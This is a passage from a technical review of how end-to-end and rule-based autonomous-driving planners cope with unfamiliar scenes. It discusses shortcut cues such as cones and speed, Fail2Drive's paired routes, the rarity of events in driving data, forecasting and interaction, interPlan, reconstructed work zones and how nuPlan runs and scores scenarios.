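Speed is a harder case than a dashboard light because it is useful for planning. A car's speed affects its braking distance and where it can reach in the next three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined how much planners rely on speed in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. They found that 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where keeping the current speed is usually close to what the human driver did.

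When VAD, the end-to-end model in the earlier braking-rule experiment, received blank images instead of camera pictures, its object detection failed completely, but the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. With the images intact and the speed input halved, the distance rose to 3.19 metres. For a small network whose only inputs were the car's own motion and a navigation command, the distance was 0.35 metres.

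A car at half the speed should plan a shorter path, so the large response to a false speed is not a fault in itself. The small response to blank images is more worrying. The images did have some effect, since VAD's planned paths crossed the road edge in 3.7% of cases without them and 2.5% with them. All of these tests were open-loop, so they do not show how often the car would have crashed.

### A planner that reacts to cones

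It is difficult to change one object in a camera image without changing anything else. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) avoids this problem by using a learned planner whose input is a list of objects and their true positions from the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers trained it to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that also has access to the simulator's information. They could move or delete an object in the list and see how the planned path changed.

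In CARLA's standard construction scenario, a large warning sign and the cones behind it block the lane, so the car has to go round them. When the researchers moved the construction site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, PlanT 2.0 still planned to swerve, though its own lane was clear. When they left the sign in the lane but removed the cones, it planned to drive straight on. The planner had learned to swerve for cones, regardless of whether anything was in its way.

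PlanT 2.0 also used the car's rotation as a cue. PDM-Lite begins to turn out from behind an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data a car that had started to turn could always continue. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle with traffic approaching and rotated it by hand. Once it was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped despite the oncoming traffic. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions had reduced this effect but not removed it.

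Removing a misleading input does not always help. Gerstenecker and colleagues gave PlanT 2.0 no information about its current speed, because in early experiments that input had led to causal confusion and worse driving. They then varied the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian. At higher limits, the planner put its stopping point closer to the pedestrian, apparently because it used the speed limit to estimate the car's speed and therefore its braking distance. A slow-moving car could then brake too little, or even accelerate.

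### Fail2Drive's paired routes

These checks altered one planned path at a time. In April 2026 the same three researchers published *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a test in which the planner drives. Its 200 CARLA routes average 219 metres and include 17 new classes of scenario. In each of the 100 pairs, one route uses an unmodified CARLA scenario or ordinary driving, and the other has the same location and traffic with one change, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. If the planner does worse on the altered route, the change is the likely reason, since a difficult bend would affect both routes equally.

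The researchers measured a success rate, which is the share of scenarios a model solves correctly, and CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. They combined the two in a harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

A combined score of zero can therefore mean that a model never succeeded, even if it completed part of the route. The researchers ran seven learned models and one rule-based planner three times on each route and averaged the results. Changes in the table are relative to the ordinary routes.

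| Model | Main input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, altered routes | Change in success | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −23.1% |
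| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rule-based) | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

On average, the seven learned models lost 22.8% of their success rate, or about 15 percentage points. A small drop does not necessarily indicate a good model, because a model that already fails on ordinary routes has fewer successes to lose. Orion lost the least but still succeeded less often on the altered routes than HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ or PlanT 2.0.

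Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four strongest learned models by the kind of change. The table shows the change in their combined score.

| What the altered route requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering round an unfamiliar obstacle | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
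| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar object | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| No reaction | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The small performance loss for slowing and stopping is encouraging, because a model that brakes for a deer after training only on human pedestrians has learned something more general than how CARLA's pedestrians look. But HiP-AD and TransFuser++ responded more reliably to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, which are shaped less like a standing person.

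The gap between 53.6% and 7.2% partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. They paired an animal crossing the road with a pedestrian crossing the road, so both routes contain a hazard and only its appearance changes. But they paired a fully blocked road with the same road without a hazard, so that difference includes the difficulty of handling any hazard as well as the effect of its being unfamiliar. The large loss shows that the models could not handle these situations, but not that new behaviour is seven times as hard to generalise as a new appearance.

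### The fully blocked road

In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. These models trained on the standard CARLA scenarios, where a car can get past every obstacle, so they had no examples of waiting for a road to clear.

PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, the largest loss of the four models. TransFuser++ had the smallest loss, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

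A related scenario puts a large wall across the road, in most cases printed with a photograph of a street. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero. SimLingo's planned path followed the road in the photograph. TransFuser++ failed too, even though it has lidar as well as a camera, and a picture could not easily mislead lidar. SimLingo did react to one wall, but it tried to change lanes, as though it could go around the wall, and crashed.

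### Pedestrians walking in the lane

Another scenario puts a small group of pedestrians in the car's lane, walking in the direction of travel. The car should follow at a safe distance or overtake if there is room. All the models had learned to follow slower vehicles, but this did not carry over well to pedestrians. The models often came too close and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed success.

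SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It is a vision-language model, which can describe the scene as well as plan a path. In these runs it slowed down somewhat, but it often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Gerstenecker and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the language in its training data.

It is less clear whether the false descriptions caused the collisions. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without generated language on 220 short CARLA routes. Language improved its driving on 14.5% of them, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Running the pedestrian scenario with language turned off would show whether describing an imaginary cyclist caused the crashes or whether both resulted from a failure to recognise the group.

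### Construction sites with one cue removed

Fail2Drive also confirmed in closed loop that PlanT 2.0 depends on cones. When the cones were removed and only the large warning sign was left in the lane, the policy's combined score fell from 100 to zero. It also swerved unnecessarily round a construction site beside its path and round a single mailbox on the centreline, roughly where a cone would be.

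TransFuser++ depended on the main warning sign. Its combined score fell from 33 to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the sign, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. SimLingo has no lidar and lost much less, so they infer that TransFuser++ had learned the pattern that CARLA's construction sites make in lidar data. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways. TransFuser++ also did badly at the unaltered construction sites, so its fall to zero was a smaller drop than it may seem.

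Using cones as a cue is reasonable. Human drivers do it too, because on most streets a row of cones means that part of the road is closed. The policy fails when it relies on cones alone and doesn't go round anything else in the lane. The models also did very badly with large unfamiliar obstacles, with combined scores between 11 and 23.

These results for individual scenarios rest on few cases. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each class has about six on average, and a variation within a class, such as removing only the cones, probably has fewer. A fall from 100 to zero is strong evidence that the model failed in those places, but weak evidence of how often it would fail across many construction sites.

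### Whether better perception would be enough

PlanT 2.0 received true object positions, so noisy cameras or missed detections cannot explain its failures. On ordinary routes, it had the best combined score of the learned models, at 86.4. On altered routes, it scored 64.8, below the 67.5 of TransFuser++, which relied on its sensors.

The original version of PlanT 2.0 receives true positions, but not for every object. Its input includes pedestrians only while they are moving, and static objects only from construction scenarios. If Fail2Drive kept these filters, a group of pedestrians that paused in the lane would disappear from the planner's input, and a hay bale might never appear in it. Some of PlanT 2.0's collisions could then come from missing input rather than bad planning.

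The construction sign is better evidence because, in the earlier experiment, it remained in the planner's input after the researchers deleted the cones, and the planner still drove at it. TransFuser++'s full-speed plan towards a vehicle it had detected and the 31 crashes that Look attributed to UniAD's planner also suggest that the planner was at fault. In other cases, perception failed. TransFuser++'s detector missed some unfamiliar obstacles that its lidar data clearly showed. Fixing only perception or only planning would therefore leave many of these failures.

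### The rule-based planner's small drop

The rule-based planner, PDMLite-F2D, lost only 1.7% of its combined score, but this is not a fair measure of how well rules cope with the unexpected. The planner had access to the simulator's true state, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to solve the new scenarios. But Fail2Drive forbids training learned models on those scenarios.

The modified PDM-Lite's high score mainly confirms that the routes are solvable. It also shows an advantage of rules: engineers who know about a blocked road can write an instruction to wait there. To find out whether rules generalise better, the researchers would have to test the original PDM-Lite on the altered routes, or a rule-based planner built by engineers who had never seen those routes. They could also add demonstrations of some new scenarios to a learned model's training data and test it on different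 new ones.

### How far the results depend on CARLA

CARLA probably makes it unusually easy for models to learn misleading cues. Its standard construction sites always have the same layout, and PDM-Lite goes round them in almost the same way each time. In the current version, pedestrians appear only when they matter to a scenario, so a model can learn to react to any pedestrian without checking whether they are about to cross. On a real street, many pedestrians stay on the pavement. The models' failures may therefore reflect narrow training data as much as imitation learning.

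Gerstenecker and colleagues describe robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Its necessity is doubtful for a model trained only on real images, which might fail in CARLA simply because the pictures look artificial.

The scoring can also give a car more points for hitting an obstacle and continuing to accelerate than for stopping, because the car may get free and finish the route, as the PlanT 2.0 study noted. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), which builds on Fail2Drive, criticises how the driving score can rank an agent that forces its way past. On the altered routes, SimLingo's driving score fell by only 13.2% while its success rate fell by 30.6%, so the success rate is the safer figure to use.

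Later systems with learned parts have already improved on the April 2026 results. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applied the idea behind DAgger, training a model partly on its own driving from shortly before an expert took over. The model's success rate on the altered routes was about 11 percentage points higher than SimLingo's, and it slowed down and stopped at fully blocked roads, which were not in its training scenarios. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports 94% success on the altered routes for its best system, compared with 55% for SimLingo. That system accumulated changes over several stages of development, so its result is not directly comparable with that of a single fixed model.

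### Evidence from real drives

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found a related problem in recordings from Boston and Las Vegas. It compared end-to-end models trained on the usual data split, in which training and test drives pass through the same places, with versions trained on a split that puts them in different places.

One test scene is a wide junction in Boston with no lane markings. In the usual data split, all the training drives cross it along the same path. Both LTF and DiffusionDrive followed that path and scored 0.90 out of 1. After training on the geographic split, LTF turned right, drove off the road and scored zero. DiffusionDrive drifted left but still scored 0.84. At a large junction in Las Vegas, LTF without local training data turned too sharply and hit a vehicle, while DiffusionDrive completed the turn.

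The Boston scene suggests that the models had memorized a route, since the camera images showed no markings indicating one. A third scene, a tight bend in a hotel driveway, is harder to interpret. Both models turned too little after training on the geographic division, but such bends are rare in the data, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. DiffusionDrive's better results show that models differ in how much they depend on familiar places.

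This supports, with real data, the general concern about misleading cues, but it does not repeat Fail2Drive's experiment, because nobody altered an obstacle while keeping the street the same. Researchers could do that with the rendering methods that already insert vehicles into recorded streets. They would render the same construction site with and without its cones and let the planner drive through both.

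## Unusual actors: rarity, forecasting and interaction

Most of the obstacles in Fail2Drive stood still or followed a simple script. Real road users choose their own movements, so a planner needs to forecast what each one will do. The forecast can fail because the actor is an unfamiliar kind, because a familiar actor does something rare, or because the actor's next move depends on what the ego vehicle does.

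Two cars that have just crashed into each other appear to the forecaster as two overlapping boxes labelled "car", both at zero speed. Recorded drives contain hardly any overlapping boxes but many cars standing in a lane, most of them queuing. A learned forecaster may therefore predict that the crashed cars will soon move off, causing the ego vehicle to wait behind them.

A pedestrian who steps into the road away from any crossing is a familiar actor doing something rare. Before that step, the pedestrian is standing at the kerb like thousands of others who stayed there, so the forecaster predicts that this one will stay too. The planner therefore maintains the car's speed and brakes too late.

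The third difficulty is that other drivers react to the ego vehicle. For example, a driver in the next lane may be just behind a gap that the ego vehicle needs to enter. The forecaster uses the driver's position and speed to predict that they will carry on as before. That may be right as long as the ego vehicle stays in its lane, but once it starts to merge, the driver may brake to let it in or speed up to close the gap. The planner may then keep the ego vehicle waiting for a gap that never opens or move it in front of someone who doesn't brake. The cars that steer at the ego vehicle in Look's experiment are an extreme case.

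### How much driving it takes to record a rare event

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) puts the nuPlan recordings at 1,282 hours. An event that happens once in 10,000 hours of driving would occur 0.13 times on average in that many hours. If such events happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the recordings contain none is e^(−0.13), or about 88%. A 95% chance of recording at least one would require about 30,000 hours, and collecting 100 examples would take about a million.

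There are also many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each happening once in 10,000 hours. A car then meets one of them every 10 hours on average, and 1,300 hours of recordings contain about 130 such events. But about 880 of the 1,000 kinds never appear in the recordings.

Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week in late 2025. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours, enough to encounter each type of once-in-10,000-hours event about ten times. Engineers still have to find those ten events, and the school-bus violations show that encountering a situation often does not guarantee that the cars will handle it correctly.

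Searching ordinary recordings can turn up very few difficult scenes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) searched a standard set of nuPlan scenarios and found 51 in which the planner PDM-Closed scored below 60 out of 100. Twenty of these were simulation faults, such as a car being placed off the road at the start. In eight more, simulated cars behaved unrealistically, and 13 involved basic planner errors such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were six collisions with pedestrians and four during merges. The simulator's crude traffic contributed to some of those ten.

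### The curse of rarity

Rare events may have little effect on training even when the data include them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) describe how the few informative examples are lost among the many ordinary ones. They say the imbalance in perception is often more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle about a thousand to one.

Training works by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers, from the average over a batch of examples. If one example in a million shows a dangerous event and each batch has 1,000 examples, 99.9% of batches contain no such event. Liu and Feng compare the variance, or random scatter, of this estimate with that of an estimate that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero:

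variance with all examples ≥ 10^r × variance with rare events only

The rarity, r, of an event is −log₁₀(p), where p is the share of examples that show it. If one example in 10,000 shows a swerving car, r is 4.

A simplified case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose about one recorded example in 10,000 contains a swerving car. Every example pushes one of the network's numbers up or down at random by about 1 unit, and swerve examples also push it up by 1 unit on average. Averaged over all the data, this useful push is only 0.0001 units. The average of the random pushes shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it takes 100 million examples to reduce the noise to the size of the useful push. In a single swerve example, the useful push is already as large as the noise, and it takes about 10,000 recorded examples to get one. Ignoring the ordinary examples therefore reduces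 the recording needed by a factor of about 10,000.

The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to the gradient, and that rare examples have gradients of the same typical size as the rest. Liu and Feng consider the second assumption most plausible early in training, and they don't require either to hold exactly. But the first seems more plausible late in training, once the network handles ordinary traffic well. Before that, ordinary examples teach it things that also matter in an emergency, such as how fast people walk. The factor of 10^r is therefore more useful for explaining why rare events are hard to learn than for estimating how much data a car needs.

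Training on crashes alone would not solve the problem. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in the preprint version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a policy also needs near misses, because it has to learn from successfully avoiding crashes as well as from failures.

### Whether more data helps

Driving models improve with more data, but with diminishing returns. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites several studies in which performance followed a power law or rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Under a logarithmic law, going from 100,000 to 200,000 hours of data helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

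*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that a small driving model's path error fell from 1.016 to 0.880 metres when its training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 video segments, but only to 0.874 with 2 million. Each run used the same number of training steps, so the model saw each segment less often as the data grew, and longer training might have brought a larger gain. These errors are also averages, so they barely reflect whether the model handles rare events.

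Deliberately adding rare scenes to the training data seems more efficient than adding randomly chosen ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found it more effective. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of data in closed loop, with unusual vehicles, cyclists, work zones and complex junctions. The Alpamayo R1 model crashed in 58.8% of the test scenes before further training and in 11.1% after training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives. Adding drives with rare events reduced the crash rate to between 0 and 5.6%.

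Randomly chosen drives therefore brought most of the improvement, which is surprising given the curse of rarity. The model may have improved partly by adapting to the simulator and its cameras. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 18 test scenes, so the rare drives prevented one or two crashes, too few to show a reliable benefit.

### Forecasting one future or several

PDM-Closed's forecasts assume constant velocity and need no training data, so an actor's unfamiliar appearance doesn't affect them. A crocodile crossing the road at 1 m/s gets the same forecast as a person crossing at the same speed. However, the forecasts also assume that anyone standing at the kerb will stay there indefinitely.

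A learned forecaster can use the actor's past movement, the map and nearby actors to output several possible paths, each with a probability. For the pedestrian, it might give a high probability to staying and a very low one to stepping out. The planner then has to decide how much weight to give the small probability.

Suppose a pedestrian is half a metre from the path of a car travelling at 10 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs about 10 metres to stop. At 5 m/s, it would need just over 3 metres. If the planner treats hitting the pedestrian as 10,000 times as bad as slowing down, and slowing down would prevent the collision, it should slow down whenever the probability that the pedestrian steps out is above 1 in 10,000. If the true probability is 1 in 5,000 but the forecast is 1 in 20,000, an error of only 0.015 percentage points makes the planner keep its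 speed when it should slow down.

Forecasts that err in the other direction cause false alarms. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 steps out, and a warning system catches 99% of those who do but also flags 1% of those who don't. It will produce about 100 false alarms for every correct one. If engineers raise the threshold to stop the needless braking, the system will miss more of the pedestrians who do step out. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that existing methods tend to be either too cautious or prone to missing dangerous events, and this trade-off helps to explain why.

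### The freezing robot problem

A planner could avoid weighing small probabilities by accepting only paths that are safe in every possible future. In dense traffic there may be no such path, in which case the car stops or never sets off. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle needs four seconds to move into a lane of 5-metre cars with 28-metre gaps between them. Each car might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 3 m/s², so after four seconds it could be up to 16 metres ahead of its constant-speed position or 24 metres behind it. Including its length, the car could occupy any part of a 45-metre stretch of road. The cars' front bumpers are only 33 metres apart, so these stretches overlap and no part of the lane is certain to be free. The same is true at the next planning cycle, and the ego vehicle keeps waiting.

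A more precise forecast would shorten the stretches of road that each vehicle might occupy, but in denser traffic they would overlap again. Human drivers can often merge because another driver makes room for them. A forecast that ignores how the ego vehicle's movement affects other drivers leaves out this possibility.

### Assuming that others will yield

The opposite mistake is to count on other drivers to make room. Suppose the ego vehicle, travelling at 10 m/s, starts to change lanes 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the other driver immediately brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 6 metres before the speeds match. If the driver does not react until the ego vehicle is fully in the lane three seconds later, the car will already have closed the gap and hit the ego vehicle.

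Hallgarten and colleagues saw this kind of collision in interPlan, their set of difficult scenarios. Some simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while assertive ones react only after it has fully merged. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with the lane-changing rule MOBIL reached the required lane in 52% of the lane-change scenarios, more often than any other established planner they tested. It avoided collisions in only 80% of those scenarios, partly because it wrongly predicted that cars approaching from behind would brake.

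Joint forecasting and planning is meant to avoid both mistakes. For each path the ego vehicle might take, the software predicts how the other actors would respond, then scores the path and the responses together. Two learned planners in interPlan, DTPP and GameFormer, combine prediction and planning in related ways. DTPP avoided collisions in 93% of the lane-change scenarios but reached the required lane in only 33%. GameFormer's figures were 87% and 30%. Both were safer than IDM with MOBIL but completed fewer lane changes. They differ from it in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the benefit of joint forecasting.

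A joint forecaster can also learn the wrong cause from recorded drives. Human drivers usually merge when the driver behind has already left room, so merging and yielding occur together in the data. A network may learn that merging makes other drivers yield, when often they had left room beforehand. This is another form of causal confusion, and it would make the planner more likely to enter gaps that a human would avoid.

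### Where the interPlan scores come from

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan by adding obstacles, actors or new destinations to recorded nuPlan scenes. The benchmark has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. None of the planners in the table below was trained on any of these scenarios. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle.

In the table, "nudge" means moving aside for a parked vehicle and "overtake" means using the oncoming lane to pass one. The last column averages the scores for light, medium and dense traffic.

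| Planner | Ordinary scenarios | interPlan | Construction | Accident | Jaywalker | Nudge | Overtake | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| IDM with MOBIL (rules) | 75 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 37 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 28 |
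| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42 but still had the highest score. More than half of its points came from the lane-change scenarios. It cannot change lanes, so it never reached the required lane, but it kept most of the points in those scenarios by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong one. Over the other 50 scenarios it averaged 30, ahead of PDM-Open at 23, DTPP at 18 and IDM at 13. The advantage of rules over learning is therefore much less consistent than it appears from the overall scores.

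The accident scenes contain crashed cars, the unfamiliar actors described earlier, and only DTPP scored above zero there. In at least one scene, it changed lanes before reaching the wreck. PDM-Closed stopped behind the crashed cars, and none of its fifteen proposals went far enough to the side to get past. A bad forecast was probably not the cause, since constant velocity correctly predicts that a stationary wreck will stay where it is.

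In the jaywalking scenes, pedestrians start to cross as the ego vehicle approaches, in places such as bus stops where a driver might expect it. PDM-Closed did worse than plain IDM, which Hallgarten and colleagues attribute to its evaluating speeds over a horizon of only two seconds. In two scenes, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, PDM-Closed swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping. PDM-Open scored 56, higher than PDM-Closed, even though it receives no information about other actors. With only ten scenes, some of these results must depend on when the car happened to arrive.

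Later work suggests that much of PDM-Closed's drop came from having too few paths to choose from. *RAD-LAD* reports a score of 72 for its rule-based planner, which extends PDM-Closed with lane changes, repeated route searches and the ability to relax some road rules when the way is blocked. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report that another variant, SPDM, scored 42.00 with 15 proposals and 63.66 with 60. Using 60 proposals reduced its score on ordinary scenarios only from 92.28 to 91.60.

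These planners appeared after interPlan, so their engineers could have known which kinds of scene to prepare for. Learned planners have also improved. The language-based planner in *RAD-LAD* scored 40 without help from rules, and Wu and colleagues report 70.87 for a policy trained by self-play.

### Work zones rebuilt from dashcam video

Ghosh and colleagues used real work zones instead of adding obstacles to ordinary scenes. They reconstructed the car's path, the road and the surrounding objects from dashcam videos recorded in 17 American cities, and loaded the results into nuPlan's simulator. To check the reconstructions, they replayed the human driver's path in each one and kept the 2,201 of 4,244 scenes in which that path scored above 90.

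The planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan drives. One of them, PlanTF, is the imitation planner from Cheng and colleagues' experiments with disturbed training data. The table shows scores with moving actors repeating their recorded movements and with all moving actors removed.

| Planner | Score | Collision rate | Score without moving actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.3 |
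| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% | 32.2 |
| PLUTO, network only (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 2.2% | 56.4 |
| PLUTO with a rule-based check (hybrid) | 57.5 | 4.7% | 62.2 |

PDM-Closed scored 20 to 35 points higher than the purely learned planners and had the lowest collision rate, but it drove very conservatively and made little progress. PlanTF also avoided most collisions by barely moving, while Diffusion Planner drove aggressively and crashed in about half of the scenes.

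Removing the moving actors had little effect on most scores. The main difficulty was the layout of cones, barriers and closed lanes, so the experiment mostly tests how planners handle unfamiliar static scenes. It provides much less evidence about how they handle pedestrians who step out or drivers who refuse to yield.

Additional training on work-zone data from just one city raised PlanTF's score across all 17 cities. With data from every city, PlanTF roughly matched a Diffusion Planner that had not received this additional training, but still scored less than half as high as PDM-Closed.

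### Why the two tests seem to disagree

PDM-Closed looks weak on interPlan and strong in the work zones partly because the two results use different baselines. Its drop from 92 to 42 on interPlan is relative to its own score on ordinary scenarios, while its lead of 20 to 35 points in the work zones is over learned planners. It also beat the learned planners by at least 17 points in Hallgarten and colleagues' original comparison.

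However, it scored 18 in interPlan's construction zones and 53 in the reconstructed ones, although the scenes are similar. In interPlan, a car that gets stuck behind the obstacle scores zero, even if it stopped safely. Ghosh and colleagues used nuPlan's usual scoring over 15 seconds, which gives a slow car credit for safety and comfort as long as it makes some minimum progress. This suits a planner that approaches cautiously and cannot change lanes. Some of the real work zones may also have left the planner's lane open.

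The check on the reconstructions probably also made the set easier. Nuplan's scoring penalises hard braking and near misses even when they are the right response, so requiring a score above 90 removes some of the most difficult encounters. The average score of the recorded human drives in Test14-hard is too low to pass this check.

The size of PDM-Closed's lead also depends on the scoring. Ghosh and colleagues normally let the ego vehicle use only the lanes the human driver had used, because cones often direct traffic into specific lanes. When they allowed every mapped lane, PDM-Closed's lead over PLUTO's network fell from 20 points to 14. Under the original lane rule, the lead fell from 20 points to 13 when other vehicles responded to the ego vehicle.

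Running the same planners on both sets under both scoring rules would show how much of the difference comes from the scenes and how much from the scoring. Reporting collisions separately from progress would distinguish a planner that gets through a work zone safely from one that stops in front of it.

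## Closed-loop tests, and how simulated traffic changes the ranking

Test14-hard, interPlan and the reconstructed work zones all run in nuPlan's simulator, so their scores depend on how that simulator moves traffic and awards points. nuPlan's recordings come from human drivers in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the recordings exclude night driving and heavy rain because these would have made the labels less accurate.

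### How nuPlan runs a scenario

A closed-loop scenario lasts 15 seconds and starts from a recorded moment, such as the one when the ego vehicle comes up behind the cyclist and the delivery van. The simulator then repeats four steps, ten times a second:

1. It gives the planner the map, the traffic lights and the positions of the other actors.
2. The planner returns a path that specifies where the car should be at each time.
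3. A controller chooses the steering and acceleration to follow that path, and a simple model of the car's motion moves it forward by a tenth of a second.
4. The simulator moves the other actors.

The controller prevents a planner from earning points with a path that no car could drive. The motion model ignores tyre slip, so the test cannot show a skid. The test also does not measure perception, because the planner receives positions that labelling software computed after the drive from both earlier and later sensor data.

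The score for a scenario multiplies two parts:

scenario score = product of the multipliers × weighted average of the other measures

| Measure | How it counts |
|---|---|
| No collision that the ego vehicle caused | Multiplier: 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Staying on the drivable road | Multiplier: 0 or 1 |
| Making some progress | Multiplier: 0 or 1 |
| Driving in the right direction | Multiplier: 0, 0.5 or 1 |
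| Time to collision | Weight 5 |
| Progress along the route | Weight 5 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Weight 4 |
| Comfort | Weight 2 |

With these weights, a policy that stays behind the cyclist and covers 60% of the human driver's distance scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 88 on the usual 0-to-100 scale, if everything else is perfect. A policy that squeezes past but fails the time-to-collision check scores 69, and one that hits the cyclist can score zero.

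Published results are averages over many scenarios, and an average can hide crashes. A planner that averages 90 might have scored 90 every time, or driven perfectly in nine scenarios out of ten and crashed in the tenth.

### What each setting can detect

nuPlan's open-loop test compares the planned path with the human driver's. Errors in heading count twice as much as errors in position, and a plan that strays too far too often scores zero. The test measures how well a planner predicts human driving, but it cannot show drift like PDM-Open's and does not check whether the plan would hit anything.

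Log replay reveals drift, because the planner continues from wherever its earlier decisions put the car. It also reveals collisions with parked vehicles and with traffic ahead. But if the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit it. The original proposal, *NuPlan* (2021), cites earlier work in which most failures in closed-loop simulation came from traffic that could not react. nuPlan reduces this problem by counting only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. Log replay also favours imitation, since every gap the human driver used opens again at the same moment.

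In nuPlan's reactive setting, the other vehicles start with their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the centre of their lane at a speed set by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). They brake for an ego vehicle directly ahead, but they ignore one moving over from the next lane until it is in front of them, and may then brake too hard. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements even in this setting. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose not to simulate their reactions because these road users are often uncooperative and hard to model. So nuPlan cannot show whether a pedestrian would have stepped back from a car that kept coming.

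The traffic can change a score even when the driving stays the same. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the human driver's recorded path on Val14, a set of about 1,100 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenarios. The score drops from 94 in log replay to 80 in IDM traffic because the other vehicles are in different places and the recorded path cannot respond to them.

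NAVSIM (2024) and Bench2Drive are also common benchmarks for end-to-end models. NAVSIM is halfway between open loop and log replay. It simulates a single plan for a few seconds among actors that do not react, then scores it on collisions, road departures, progress and comfort. This catches a plan that leads into a parked car, but not drift, because the planner never has to continue from its own mistakes. Bench2Drive, as Look notes, runs models in full closed loop in the CARLA simulator, so the camera images change as the car moves, though the streets are artificial.

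### Opposite winners in open and closed loop

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found that a planner's score depended heavily on whether it was tested in open or closed loop. Their small learned planner, PDM-Open, had the highest open-loop score of the planners they compared, 86, but in closed loop it scored only 50 in log replay and 54 in IDM traffic. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 to 93 in closed loop but in the low 40s in open loop.

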